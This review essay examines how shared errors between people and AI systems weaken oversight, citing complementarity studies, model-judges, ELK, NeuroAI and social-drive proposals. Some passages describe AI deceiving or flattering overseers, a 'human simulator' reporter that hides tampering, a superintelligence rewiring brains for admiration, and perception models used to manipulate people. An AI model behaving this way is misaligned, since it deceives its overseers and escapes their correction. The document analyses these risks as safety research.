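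$$\kappa = \frac{2q - 0.02}{0.18}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = 0.01 + 0.09\,\kappa$$

| Error consistency | Both wrong | They disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

With an error consistency of 1, the person never objects to a wrong answer, so their review has no effect. If errors are independent, the person disagrees with nine out of ten of the machine's errors. But in this example the person is the one who is wrong in half of all disagreements, so the error rate falls to 1% only if someone settles every disagreement correctly.

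Error consistency can also mislead when the machine is much more accurate than the person. Suppose the machine errs on only 1% of cases, and the person gets all of those wrong too, plus another 9% of cases. The person catches none of the machine's errors, yet $\kappa$ is only 0.17, because most of the person's mistakes are ones the machine doesn't make. A more useful figure for oversight is how often people are right when the machine is wrong.

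### Teams of people and machines

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) measured how much is gained by combining the answers of people and image classifiers. The researchers took 1,200 ImageNet pictures from 16 everyday categories and distorted each one at four strengths. A group of 145 people classified the resulting 4,800 images without seeing any other answers, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five networks, trained to varying degrees on distorted pictures, classified the same images. The team then used a statistical model to combine the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each.

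After allowing for the true label, the judgments of a person and a network had a correlation of about 0.4. For two people it was about 0.7, and for two networks between 0.65 and 0.75. In the team's model, combining two equally good judges with a correlation of $\rho$ makes the evidence stronger than one judge's by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

A second judge adds about 8% when its correlation with the first is 0.7, and about 20% when it is 0.4. A person paired with a network could therefore beat two people even if the network was less accurate than the person, and could beat two networks even if the person was less accurate than the network. This happened only when the person and the network were fairly close in accuracy. AlexNet, the weakest network, didn't always add more than a second person would have.

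Steyvers and colleagues conclude that AI advice should be as independent of human judgment as possible, and point out that this conflicts with building models that imitate human processing. The conflict applies to most of the methods in the earlier sections. If training makes a network's errors more like people's without making it more accurate, the network becomes less useful as a second opinion.

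Two studies from 2026 tested language models on work closer to real oversight. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. The most common answer among three raters was right on 62.5% of questions, and a Claude Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22%, compared with 13% if their errors had been independent. When Sonnet was wrong, the raters' answer was right 36.7% of the time. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have scored 78.0%.

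The team did not find a reliable way to tell whether to trust the person or the model on a given question. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–model pairing, and for each one picked the rule that did best on the test questions. Even with that advantage, the combined answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than those of the person or the model alone, whichever was better. The potential gain from combining answers may also be smaller in ordinary use, because the team deliberately chose tasks on which models did badly.

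Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found less room for improvement from combining people and AI. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of their questions correctly, and people answered 49.9% correctly. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and combining their answers by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%. But in a narrower task, checking the facts in AI outputs, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that combining human and AI judgments based on the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone.

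Results from medicine also differ. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, language models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of those cases. But in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than two groups of doctors on 40 cases. Before the doctors saw its answers, neither group had a correct majority on any case the model got wrong. Both groups and the model failed on four cases. Individual doctors may still have caught some of the model's errors, since the study counted a group as right only if more than half its members were.

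Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, describe a related problem, the "dominance trap", in which a much stronger machine can erode people's willingness or ability to correct it. They also find that a human-machine team can outperform both its members even though people tend to defer to machines, provided the two make different errors.

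A person who doesn't know how good the AI is needs even more independence. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when someone estimating a quantity can use an AI's estimate with a guarantee of doing no worse on average than by ignoring it, and better in at least some circumstances. In their basic model, this is possible only if

$$\gamma < \delta \, \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H \mid \theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H)}$$

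Here $\theta$ is the truth and $\phi_H$ is the person's estimate. The fraction is the share of variation in the person's estimates that is noise. $\gamma$ is the largest covariance the person thinks possible between their errors and the AI's, and $\delta$ is the smallest covariance they think possible between the AI's estimate and the truth. If the person's estimates are half noise, $\gamma$ has to be less than half of $\delta$, and if they are a tenth noise, less than a tenth. So the more accurate the person is, the smaller $\gamma$ has to be relative to $\delta$. On real forecasting questions, Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated. Asking a model to concentrate on what others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it.

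### When people see the machine's answer

Overseers often see the machine's answer before giving their own, which can make their errors more like the machine's, however differently it works. Shi and colleagues showed some raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order and without the model's confidence. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. But people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, and rose by 7.3 percentage points on those it got right.

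A different kind of help had a similar effect. A Gemini model split each task into steps and filled in the answers it was confident about, leaving people to complete or correct the rest. People's accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. In one set of detailed plans for AI agents, raters recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2% or 84.9% with help, depending on the method.

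The team warns that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect, and that persuasive rationales may explain part of the first result. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues also found that people did better with a model's two best answers mainly when those suggestions were right, but didn't do comparably worse when they were wrong. The researchers tested this only on questions where the model had low confidence, which may have made people less inclined to follow it.

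What an AI assistant shows people seems to affect their judgment. Jain and colleagues found that people relied too heavily on an AI that displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but judged more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Evidence can help people notice something without giving them a conclusion. Asking people for their own answer first might also protect their independence, though Shi and colleagues suggested this without testing it.

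### Models that judge one another

Developers increasingly use one model to check another because human review is slow and expensive. The concern is then that the two models make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measures this overlap with an extension of error consistency that accounts for the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

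In one study, nine language models marked the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. These judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because better models also resembled the judges more. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, which had an answer key, the smaller Qwen scored 41% and Llama 51%.

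When one model trained another, the student also improved more if the two had made different mistakes beforehand. Goel and colleagues trained larger students on the answers of smaller supervisors, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The students improved by an average of 7.4 points and became more accurate than their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy. The team couldn't make a model less similar while keeping its ability the same, so these results don't prove that similarity caused the difference in improvement.

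Models' mistakes also seem to be becoming more alike. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern and finds that errors overlap further when models share a developer or architecture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

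People can help even where they are less accurate than the machines, if they tend to make different errors. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the correlation between errors was 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 for a person and a model. Choosing the correct answer whenever either model gave it would have produced 74.9% accuracy. Doing the same with people and either model would have produced at least 78.1%.

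### Whether newer models err more like people

That advantage would shrink if models began to share people's mistakes. On distorted pictures, models still share people's mistakes much less than people share each other's. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports an average error consistency of 0.43 between two people on a standard benchmark. A large version of CLIP scored 0.28 against people, and Imagen, an image generator adapted to classify pictures, scored 0.31.

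Wolff and colleagues raised CLIP's score to 0.37 just by blurring its input pictures. They argue that the blur imitates what people can see in the benchmark's 200-millisecond glimpses. It also lowered CLIP's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the human average. If the person and machine in the earlier example had CLIP's consistency scores before and after blurring, the blur would raise their shared errors from 3.5% to 4.3% of cases, not counting the extra mistakes it would cause the machine to make.

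Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible consistency with people on this benchmark is 0.674, for a model with 67% accuracy. The highest possible score falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%, so the most human-like model can't also be the most accurate. A falling score in a very accurate model also doesn't mean that people have become better at correcting it, because its few remaining errors may be ones that people also make.

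*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* compares models on distortions that people find about equally hard. Models trained on both pictures and text had the most consistently human-like errors, but none came close to the error consistency between people. Four models in the silhouette test by Athreya and Malladi did reach that level. Across all 45 models, however, accuracy and error consistency had a rank correlation of only 0.38, so more accurate models did not reliably make more human-like errors.

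People and machines may share more of their mistakes in everyday reasoning. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes problems in which changing one word makes both people and language models fail. For example, both can usually tell when soup will get warmer, but they do worse with soup that stands on a table and gets colder. In 15 of 22 groups of problems, a small open model, gemma-4-12b, matched individual people's answers about as well as people matched one another's. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) also finds that reasoning models make broadly the same kinds of errors as people, though the order of the material affects the models less.

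For chart reading, by contrast, *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) reports error patterns clearly different from people's, although the models tested are now old. These studies used different models and different tests, so they don't establish a trend. There is much stronger evidence that models are becoming more like one another than that they are becoming more like people.

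### A reporter that repeats what people would think

Training can also create shared errors in a system that has better information than its overseers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary vault, where an AI protects a diamond using machinery too complicated for the owners to follow. One part of the AI, the predictor, works out what would happen under each possible plan and what the camera would show. The owners approve plans whose predicted video looks good. But a plan might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera keep showing it.

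To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering. The owners therefore add a reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They train it on simple cases where people can be sure what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

Two different reporters could pass this training. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator checks whether the diamond's position is inside the vault. A "human simulator" gives the answer it predicts a person would reach from watching the video. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened. If the diamond is gone but looks safe on video, the translator answers that it's gone, while the simulator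 answers that it's safe.

When the training answers contain mistakes, a simulator can score higher than a translator. If people get 2% of the training questions wrong, a perfect translator's answers will differ from the answer key on that 2%, while a perfect simulator will copy every mistake and match the key throughout. The simulator's error consistency with the people it reports to is then 1, so it can't catch any of their mistakes.

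Removing the mistakes wouldn't solve the problem, because both reporters would then score perfectly and training might produce either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state as a possible remedy. A simulator that considers only the video would then receive less reward. But a reporter could use the internal state only as a source of random numbers for choosing among explanations that a person would find consistent with the video, which would make its answers more varied but no more truthful.

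This is a thought experiment, and Christiano and colleagues don't claim that every system trained this way would become a human simulator. They look for methods that would work even in the worst case. Human-like concepts might make direct translation easier to learn, because there would be less to translate. But a system that can accurately model human perception could also simulate a human observer, so human-like perception alone doesn't determine which reporter training would produce.

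### Where to want likeness, and where difference

Human-like perception is most useful when human judgment is the standard. A system that judges whether two pictures look alike, or whether an owner would object to what a robot is about to do, succeeds if it predicts people's considered answer. Human-like perception can also help an operator who has only seconds to anticipate a machine's next move, though experience with that machine's failures might help just as much.

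Differences between people and machines are more useful when there is a fact that people can get wrong and some way to settle a disagreement. Examples include a second reading of a medical scan, a check on a factual claim and a search for sabotage in an AI agent's work. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of research on AI advisers, similarly concludes that for some characteristics, including expertise, an adviser who complements the decision-maker is more valuable than one who resembles them.

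Many jobs call for an AI that shares people's concepts, so that it can communicate with them, but detects trouble in different ways. An AI that monitors a warehouse, for example, should look for signs of danger that its human supervisor would miss, but report them in terms the supervisor understands, with evidence the supervisor can check. Training the whole system to match people's answers could help it communicate but make it worse at detecting dangers that people miss.

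## Copying human cognition more widely, and the weaknesses copied with it

The methods described so far copy particular human behaviours, such as grouping pictures or naming objects. Some researchers want to copy much more, because they regard the human brain as the best working model of a safe intelligence. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) review the main proposals in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. They point out that people are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that people cope with unfamiliar situations, explore safely, understand what others mean and cooperate. If these abilities come from the brain's structure and learning methods, engineers might be able to reproduce them in AI systems.

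The review covers eight proposals. Four of them would copy very different things:

| What engineers would copy | Hoped-for safety benefit | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory systems | Fewer errors on attacked or unfamiliar inputs | Networks that predict neurons in the visual cortex of mice and monkeys |
| Brain activity together with bodily movement | Safe exploration and human-like learning | A simulated rat whose controlling network learned to imitate real rats |
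| The brain's wiring and individual neurons | All the safety-relevant traits of a human mind | Early work on simulating a fly's nervous system |
| The brain's built-in rewards | Goals closer to human ones | Data mainly from songbirds, fruit flies and rodents |

The sensory proposal is the closest to a real test. Its main tool is a sensory digital twin, a network that learns to predict how an animal's neurons respond to what it sees or hears. Mineault and colleagues pooled published studies and estimated that a twin would need about 3 hours of recordings from monkey V1, 8 hours from mouse V1 and 26 hours from monkey V4 to account for 80% of the explainable variation in a neuron's responses. These are best-case figures, because the test pictures were much like the training pictures. Researchers could then study the twin to find out what makes biological vision robust.

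Mineault and colleagues knew of no network that had been trained purely on neural recordings at scale and then tested against attacks, so they ran a simulation with an adversarially trained network standing in for the brain. Some student networks learned only this teacher's labels, while others also learned to match the similarity structure of its internal activity. On a simple digit task with little training data, accuracy under attack was 45% with labels alone and 62% with matching. Adversarial training reached 68%, and adding matching to it gained at most one more point. On CIFAR-10, the benefit of matching shrank and eventually disappeared as the team added noise to the teacher's activity, which suggests that matching may help less with brain recordings, since they are always noisy.

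A real brain might also be a worse teacher than this one, which had the same architecture as its students and was designed to be robust. The monkey neurons that Guo and colleagues attacked were not robust. Mineault and colleagues themselves see only a narrow direct path from neural data to robust machines, and are more hopeful that a better understanding of the brain will inspire new methods.

The most ambitious proposal is to simulate a whole human brain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that this might be a safer route to general intelligence than others because people would understand such a mind, it would inherit human values, and it would need so much equipment that society could see it coming. Mineault and colleagues find flaws in all three reasons. People may not be able to follow a mind that runs much faster than their own, human motives include aggression and power-seeking,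 and crude simulations might speed up the development of better ones. But they add that a simulation only has to be safer than the alternatives. A workshop they cite rated whole-brain simulation as potentially neuroscience's most valuable contribution to AI safety, but also the least feasible.

They therefore recommend copying selected traits, such as robust perception and cooperation, and leaving out harmful ones. That requires knowing which brain mechanisms produce which traits.

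### Building in the drives behind kindness

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, is more specific about what to select. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with random settings and learns during a person's life. The steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified drives, including those behind compassion, spite and the sense of justice. An adult's cortex is far too complex to copy piece by piece, but engineers might be able to copy some of the simpler drives that train it.

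Byrnes, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, imagines that someone has built a powerful AI that learns as the brain does and pursues its rewards with no concern for people. He would change those rewards. "Sympathy Reward" is positive when the AI thinks that a person it regards as a friend is feeling pleasure, and negative when it thinks the person is suffering. "Approval Reward" works the same way when that person is thinking about the AI. Byrnes argues that in people, Approval Reward produces the wish to be liked and, in time, pride in being honest or helpful.

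Byrnes thinks the same brain circuit also produces spite. Put very simply, the reward is $f \times p$, where $p$ is the other person's apparent pleasure and $f$ is positive for friends and negative for enemies. An engineer could always keep $f$ positive, so that the AI would never enjoy anyone's suffering. But Byrnes warns that this may not be so simple, because sympathy seems to involve briefly simulating what someone else feels, and an AI without one of the major human emotions might do that badly.

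Either drive could be disastrous in a powerful system. An AI with only Sympathy Reward might put everyone on a heroin drip. One that mainly wanted approval might flatter and deceive people to get it, since seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. Byrnes would therefore encourage honesty indirectly, by building in a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding, which he believes can grow into pride in telling others the truth. He offers his own temperament as an example.

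No one has tested this on an AI system. Byrnes's earlier essay *Social drives 1* presents the brain circuit as a hypothesis, and he describes his notes as very far short of a finished plan. In a comment on his essay *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he says he has strong concerns that Approval Reward won't work in such an AI.

Some small experiments support the simpler point that knowing about another's distress is not enough to make an agent help. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, trained simulated agents to keep their own internal state healthy. Some agents could observe a partner's state, while for others the partner's distress directly worsened their own. In three simple environments, only agents with this direct link learned to help.

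Suppose, for example, that sharing food lowers an agent's well-being by 1 unit and raises its partner's by 3. If the partner's well-being counts towards the agent's own with weight $c$, sharing changes the agent's well-being by $3c - 1$, which benefits the agent only if $c$ is above one third. An agent that merely observes its partner has a $c$ of zero, so sharing never benefits it, however accurately it perceives the partner's hunger.

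In a follow-up, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), agents also learned to help as they got better at reading a partner's state from its outward expressions. This is closer to human sympathy, but an agent whose own state improves whenever its partner looks content may gain as much from changing the partner's expression as from relieving the partner's hunger. The agents in the experiments were not capable of this, but the agents Byrnes proposes would be.

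### Human biases in language models

Copying human traits could also reproduce human errors of judgment. Language models are a natural place to look for these errors, because they learn mostly from human writing.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports tests of seven models for six well-known biases. Only anchoring, the pull of a number mentioned beforehand on a later estimate, matched the human direction in every model, with an average effect of 0.163 on a scale where positive values are human-like. The average for framing was −0.336. People tend to avoid risks when a choice is described as a gain and take them when it is described as a loss, but the models' preferences shifted in the opposite direction. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (sticking with a failing course of action) were also reversed in all seven models, but the evidence for these three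 is weak because there were only five test items per bias.

Learning from human text therefore doesn't simply reproduce human biases. The reversals may occur because the models' training data describes these famous tests and the models overcorrect. A user who expects a model to share the usual human biases will often be wrong about the direction of its bias.

Anchoring itself seems fairly robust. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models negotiate prices and told the sellers to use anchoring. The tactic worked on models as it does on people, though less well on reasoning models. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) describes earlier tests of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in which some models were more susceptible than others and changing the prompt helped only to a limited extent. It also warns that similar behaviour is not evidence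 of the same underlying process.

Models seem to get these biases mainly from their initial training on text. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) separates the effects of this training from the effects of later training data and random variation between training runs. Initial training had by far the most influence, and randomness added a little variation. This fits the idea that models pick up biases from human writing, although models with different initial training can also differ in size and design.

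Appeals that sway people can also make models more likely to comply with requests they should refuse. Some vision-language models will accept a user's false claim about what a photograph shows.

### Illusions, including some that people don't see

Visual illusions make it easier to separate human-like processing from knowledge of human reactions, because a researcher can remove the part of a picture that causes the illusion. Watanabe (2026) did this in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, using new drawings of 25 illusions. Watanabe drew each illusion in its usual form, in a reversed form and in a control form without the elements that cause it, such as the arrowheads or fins that make one of two equal lines look longer in the Müller-Lyer illusion. Watanabe then asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 differently worded questions about 300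 images, with extended thinking on and off, and collected 460,800 answers.

When he asked for the physical fact, such as which line was actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. Haiku gave it 3% of the time with thinking and 13% without. When he told the models the true answer and asked how the picture looked, they gave the illusory answer 71% to 89% of the time. People also continue to see an illusion after learning the truth.

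However, a question such as "Even so, which line looks longer?" encourages a model to pick a line. For illusions with two possible directions, Watanabe therefore counted only the answers that named a side and calculated

$$D = \frac{n_{\text{illusion}}}{n_{\text{illusion}} + n_{\text{other}}}$$

where the numerator counts answers that named the side the illusion favours. Reversing a drawing also reverses the illusion, so a model that always answered "top" would score 0.5. After hearing the truth, Sonnet with thinking scored 0.85, so its answers did mostly follow the drawing. Haiku without thinking scored 0.55, little better than chance.

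The control images gave a very different result for five of the figures. In the Kanizsa triangle, three notched discs suggest the corners of a triangle that isn't there. Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the effect for people, but the models still reported a triangle 90% to 100% of the time. Sonnet reported it more often for the controls than for the real illusion. Both models also reported apparent movement or shimmer in two patterns after he had removed the features that cause it. Before the main experiment, he had found the illusion's name and typical answer in summaries of the models' thinking, which came before their replies.

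This is a failure to see as people do, although it can pass for human-like vision if researchers test only the original illusions. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) report a similar bias in vision-language models, which overwhelmingly called classic illusions real whether or not someone had altered the picture. They suspect imbalanced training data is the cause. When they gave a model tools for drawing lines, cropping and comparing parts of an image, it could place lines accurately to the pixel and still reach the wrong conclusion from them.

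### Borrowed answers and shared mechanisms

A model can acquire a human weakness by learning what people say or by processing information in a similar way. The false triangles suggest learning from descriptions. Sonnet's answers to the reversed drawings are better evidence of similar processing, because just recognising the figure would not be enough to determine which side to choose. Watanabe also cites earlier work in which networks trained for prediction reproduced an illusion of motion. But he acknowledges that his results can't distinguish perception from detailed knowledge of how people describe such figures.

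The difference affects what developers can do about the weakness. If a model has learned to say "triangle" whenever it recognises a certain arrangement of discs, more training examples without the illusion should help. A human-like mechanism is harder to correct because it may be useful. In the checker-shadow illusion, two squares of the same grey look different because one appears to lie in shadow and the visual system adjusts for the shadow. The same adjustment helps people recognise a surface in both sun and shade. A network that copied it would probably become more robust to changes in lighting but also susceptible to the illusion.

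Developers may not have to choose between how a picture looks and what it physically contains, because Sonnet could report either, depending on the question. The instructions for an inspection robot could specify measurements instead of appearances. This works only if the system keeps the physical information and someone knows when to ask for it. Building human limits into the earliest stages, for example by heavily blurring the input, could permanently discard that information.

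### People also deceive and seek power

An AI that accurately copied human motives might still behave badly. People lie, fight wars and favour their own groups, and Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that a simple copy of the brain would reproduce such faults. Choosing an admirable person to copy would not solve the problem either. Identical twins can lead very different lives, so a copy with different experiences might not share the original's good character.

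It is especially uncertain how human-like motives would hold up in a system far more powerful than anyone around it. Byrnes imagines a pessimist and an optimist arguing about this. The pessimist thinks people behave well partly because others might catch and shame them. A superintelligent AI could find plans that nobody would discover, and if it wanted admiration, it might alter people's brains so that they adored it. The optimist replies that people also act out of pride, and may care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, whom nobody can brainwash. The optimist adds that Lee Kuan Yew held great power for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble. Byrnes concludes that good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if designers set them up correctly.

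Byrnes argues that designers who follow a human template can use their experience with people to think of what might go wrong, which they can't do with an unprecedented design. People know a great deal about flattery, ambition and corruption, and they have built courts, audits and elections to limit the damage. But these safeguards depend on wrongdoers thinking at about the same speed as everyone else and being unable to make thousands of copies of themselves. Familiarity with human failings is therefore likely to help more with foreseeing misconduct than with stopping it.

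Human-likeness also helps less if it is only partial. Someone who had seen Sonnet report the usual illusions would reasonably expect it to see no triangle in the altered Kanizsa figure, but Sonnet reported one. The same could happen with motives, since a system that shows ordinary sympathy in conversation may lack whatever stops a decent person from abusing power.

Carlsmith doubts that safe motives have to be human-like. He would judge motives by whether they lead an AI to behave safely when it actually gets a chance to go rogue. By that standard, a strange motive that keeps an AI safe when it could gain power is better than a familiar one that doesn't. This is the right standard for judging conduct, but developers can't safely test an AI by offering it real power.

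### Using a model of human perception against people

Mineault and colleagues list as one benefit of sensory digital twins that they could help machines work with people by predicting what a person will perceive. Someone could also use those predictions to manipulate people, by applying the search method that attackers use against classifiers to a model of a person and looking for normal-looking pictures with the strongest predicted reaction. The more accurate the model is, the more likely these pictures are to work on real people.

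In laboratory experiments, altered images made with adversarially trained networks changed what people reported seeing much more often than images made with ordinary networks did. Making machine vision more robust and human-like can therefore also produce better tools for misleading human vision. But getting someone to misidentify an animal after a brief glimpse is very different from changing their vote or beliefs, which depend on far more than perception.

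Tailoring images to one person would require information about that person, though perhaps not much. Mineault and colleagues describe a digital twin trained on eight mice that needed only 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse to reach a level of performance that otherwise took 76 minutes. Digital twins of humans remain speculative. A company could more easily build a model from what people click on and how long they look, without brain recordings.

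Defenders could use such models too, for example to screen advertisements for images that produce a strong reaction through details viewers wouldn't notice. But a manipulator needs only one such image that the screening model misses. Developers can reduce the risk by restricting access to models of particular people and by not training systems to maximise the reactions those models predict. Avoiding such training matters even without a human manipulator, because an AI that seeks approval and can predict what people will perceive would have a motive to mislead them and the ability to do so.
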